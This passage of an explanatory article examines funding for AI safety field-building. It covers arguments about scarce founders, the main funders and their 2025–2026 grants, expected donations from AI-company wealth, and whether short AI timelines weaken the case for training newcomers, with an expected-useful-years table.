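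The claim is about "marginal" hires, the people an employer would do without if it had slightly less money. Suppose such a person would produce 1 unit of value a year at Redwood, and the next candidate would produce 0.8. If the first person leaves to start a workshop series, Redwood loses only 0.2 units a year, so the series needn't achieve much to be worth it. But if the next candidate would otherwise have done equally useful work elsewhere in AI safety, the field loses the whole unit. Asya's argument is therefore strongest if good researchers are competing for too few jobs.

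It also assumes that researchers would make good founders. Buck Shlegeris didn't know how many of these hires could do this, but thought those who could should strongly consider it. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agreed that the field does too little field-building, but put more weight on researchers doing some of it alongside their research. Zabel's 2022 update supports Greenblatt's view. Her team's survey work suggested that good direct work could recruit people as effectively as field-building, because new ideas raise further questions and new organisations create jobs.

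Some of the vacancies were senior. Constellation was looking for a chief executive to set its direction. Asya also listed projects that needed someone to run them:

- writing and videos about AI risk for new audiences
- retreats where promising students meet people who work in AI safety
- events that bring together people who disagree about AI
- introductory workshops for policymakers, journalists and academics
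- larger conferences for newcomers
- programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area for people in mid-career

One commenter thought people held back from field-building because they feared it wasn't a real career, and suggested that Coefficient insure them. Anyone it encouraged to try would get $2,000 to $5,000 a month for up to five years if the project failed and they couldn't find another decent job. This would cost at most $300,000 a person, or $15,000 for someone who found work after three months. The idea looks cheap beside Coefficient's other grants, although the payments might lead some people to search less hard for a job.

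EA Funds also thinks founders are scarce, but when it launched the Transformative AI Fund, it argued that the field has plenty of fellowships, courses and grants for learning skills, and much less to help people start organisations. It says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot happens. A funder who accepts this argument would support new organisations before expanding another fellowship, whereas Asya's case supports funding both.

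Neither argument shows that money no longer matters. Arkose had a founder, staff and a running programme, but closed in 2025 for lack of $200,000. Funders are short of people to run the projects they want, but that does little to help someone whose project doesn't interest them.

### Which other funders pay for field-building?

The Survival and Flourishing Fund supports field-building, though mostly in modest amounts. It recommended $34.3 million in grants in its 2025 round, well above the $10–20 million it had planned. About an eighth of that, $4.3 million, was for ten organisations that mainly recruit, train or connect people. The largest sums among these were $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure and $1 million for PIBBSS, which brings researchers from other sciences into AI safety. About $1.9 million of the $4.3 million depended on matching donations.

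The Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to give $10–20 million through its main track in 2026 and smaller sums through two others, but it gave $63 million in its main round, including $29 million from Moskovitz, a new donor. The remaining $34 million is almost the same as the fund recommended in 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz.

The Long-Term Future Fund used to pay for small field-building projects. According to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its managers set aside about $2.8 million of the remaining money for existing applicants and similar projects, largely through Lightcone Commons, and about $900,000 for the Transformative AI Fund. The new fund treats field-building as secondary to technical safety and governance. It expects most of its grants to achieve little and a few to achieve a great deal.

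The OpenAI Foundation has much more money, but its announced priorities leave little room for field-building. It describes its "AI Resilience" programme as support for practical technical solutions. The foundation's other grants are even further from field-building. Its *Update on the People-First AI Fund* reports that the foundation completed a $50 million commitment to community nonprofits in the United States and promised $50 million more in 2026. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces over $125 million for scientific datasets.

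OpenAI does pay for training. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside safety researchers, partly to "develop the next generation of talent". It is due to run from September 2026 to February 2027. People who worry that field-building supplies staff to AI companies will want to know where the fellows go afterwards.

Established foundations and governments mostly pay for direct work. Manifund expected Schmidt Sciences, founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, to double its AI safety giving to $20 million in 2026, with a focus on academic research. The Packard and McGovern foundations and four AI companies helped pay for a safety research fund of over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, made five grants in the first half of 2026, some to help regulators test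 AI models.

Research money can still bring people into the field. The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund whose backers include OpenAI, Microsoft and the Australian government. The institute reports that the first round drew more than 800 applicants from 466 institutions in 42 countries, and that it chose 60. Some of those 60 probably hadn't worked on alignment before. A grant to a newcomer adds a researcher to the field, but no funder would record it as field-building.

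### Money that hasn't arrived

The largest new source of funding may be people who got rich working at AI companies, especially Anthropic. EA Funds cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37–100 billion a year to what people intend to give. Ransohoff expects much of the early spending to go towards making the arrival of advanced AI go well. By comparison, total AI safety philanthropy in 2026 is less than $2 billion.

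But in early September 2026 the money still depended on two pending stock-market listings, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Employees usually have to wait months after a listing before they can sell their shares. Forecasts for existing funders have also been unreliable. In the summer, Manifund expected Longview to move $350 million in 2026, but by November it had lowered its forecast to $200 million.

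Coefficient and EA Funds both treat the possible wave of new donors as a reason to spend now. Organisations take time to hire and plan, so a dollar today can do more than a dollar in two years. One commenter on Asya's post made a similar case for field-building, since it produces the people and projects that new donors will need.

This argument resembles the optimism of early 2022, when organisations expanded because they assumed FTX's money would keep coming. If the new donors don't appear, or prefer other causes, many organisations that have recently grown will depend on Coefficient for their next grant. Multi-year grants reduce this risk for a while. A new organisation could reduce it further by keeping its fixed costs low until a second funder has committed.

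### Will AI overtake newcomers before they become useful?

The most serious objection to expansion came from another commenter on Asya's post, who expected AI to surpass the best human experts in 2028. The commenter guessed that half of those who started seriously studying or working on AI safety in the following year would never catch up with AI systems as researchers. The commenter would already have begun cutting back on the earliest stages of training. Newcomers who can't help with research would also find it harder to get a mentor, because the mentor would gain nothing from working with them.

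Asya replied that many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so most field-building still looks good even if AI advances very fast. Asya conceded that the objection partly applied to work with high-school students. Others argued that AI could help newcomers learn faster and fill gaps in their skills.

Asya's evidence comes from experience as a grantmaker, and grantmakers are more likely to hear about people who progress quickly. How quickly people seem to progress also depends on whether you count from when they first hear about AI risk or from when they start working on it. Marius Hobbhahn received a book on AI risk in his first week at university in 2015, began safety research in 2022, and founded Apollo after doing MATS in early 2023. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, first heard about AI risk at 14. After finishing his degree in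 2020, he spent about a year on three internships, the first of which he calls "kind of useless" for its impact. Funders can expect results much sooner from a fellowship than from a summer camp.

The cost of a delay can be estimated. Suppose, with invented odds, that there is a 50% chance that AI overtakes human researchers in two years, a 30% chance that it takes five years and a 20% chance that it takes fifteen. Suppose also that people contribute nothing after that. Someone who needs *d* years of preparation can then expect

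0.5 × max(0, 2 − *d*) + 0.3 × max(0, 5 − *d*) + 0.2 × max(0, 15 − *d*)

years of useful work.

| Preparation needed | Expected useful years | Useful years if AI overtakes in exactly two |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 2 |
| Six months | 5.0 | 1.5 |
| One year | 4.5 | 1 |
| Three years | 3.0 | 0 |
| Five years | 2.0 | 0 |

Even with an even chance of being overtaken in two years, a one-year delay doesn't lose very much of the expected work, because most of that work comes from the slower scenarios. The last column applies to a funder who is nearly certain that AI will take only two years, or who thinks work in that scenario matters far more. In that case, anyone who needs three years would be too late.

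Short timelines also weaken the case for expensive programmes more than for cheap ones. By BlueDot's estimate, its 2022 course cost £7,520 for each person it added to the field, which is cheap even if that person contributes for only one year. Linsefors guessed that MATS spends about $50,000 per participant. If a quarter of participants wouldn't otherwise have entered the field, each added person costs $200,000. That is about $44,000 per useful year if they contribute for four and a half years, and $200,000 if they contribute for one. However, MATS fellows start doing research during the programme.

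The evidence now favours the sceptic more than it did when Asya replied. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In September 2026, Mahajan and Trefethen noted that AI had begun to contribute new knowledge in parts of mathematics, where people can check a breakthrough without collecting new data.

Safety research is only partly like mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. A researcher can rerun an experiment, but it is much harder to check whether an AI system will behave well in untested situations. People will also have reason to want humans to check any safety research that AI systems do on themselves. Checking this work takes good judgement and knowledge of the field, which newcomers take longest to acquire. A fellowship that mainly teaches people to run standard machine-learning experiments is therefore more exposed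 to automation than one that teaches them to choose problems and find mistakes.

The sceptic's objection applies even less to policy, communication and management. One commenter replied that most of the impact of people in AI safety comes from helping others understand AI and what is at stake, and very little from their research. The sceptic agreed that the objection applied much less to policy and communications, but thought that AI agents would soon replace people who knew little about AI safety, even as managers of other agents. Another commenter wrote that field-builders were already shifting towards policy researchers, managers, recruiters, communicators and operations staff.

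Some of these people, such as experienced managers and press officers, need little preparation because they already have the main skill and only have to learn the subject, while a student has to learn both. But research programmes have also produced founders and managers, including Hobbhahn and Ryan Kidd, so a funder that cut those programmes sharply would get fewer of the people it says are scarcest.

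Coefficient has responded to short timelines by spending faster. Zabel now leads a team that plans for transformative AI arriving within a few years, while Coefficient's other AI teams plan for a range of dates. Coefficient also seems to have changed its target audience. In 2022, Zabel expected her team to spend more time on projects for high-school students. Asya's 2026 list has none, and includes programmes for mid-career professionals and workshops for policymakers.
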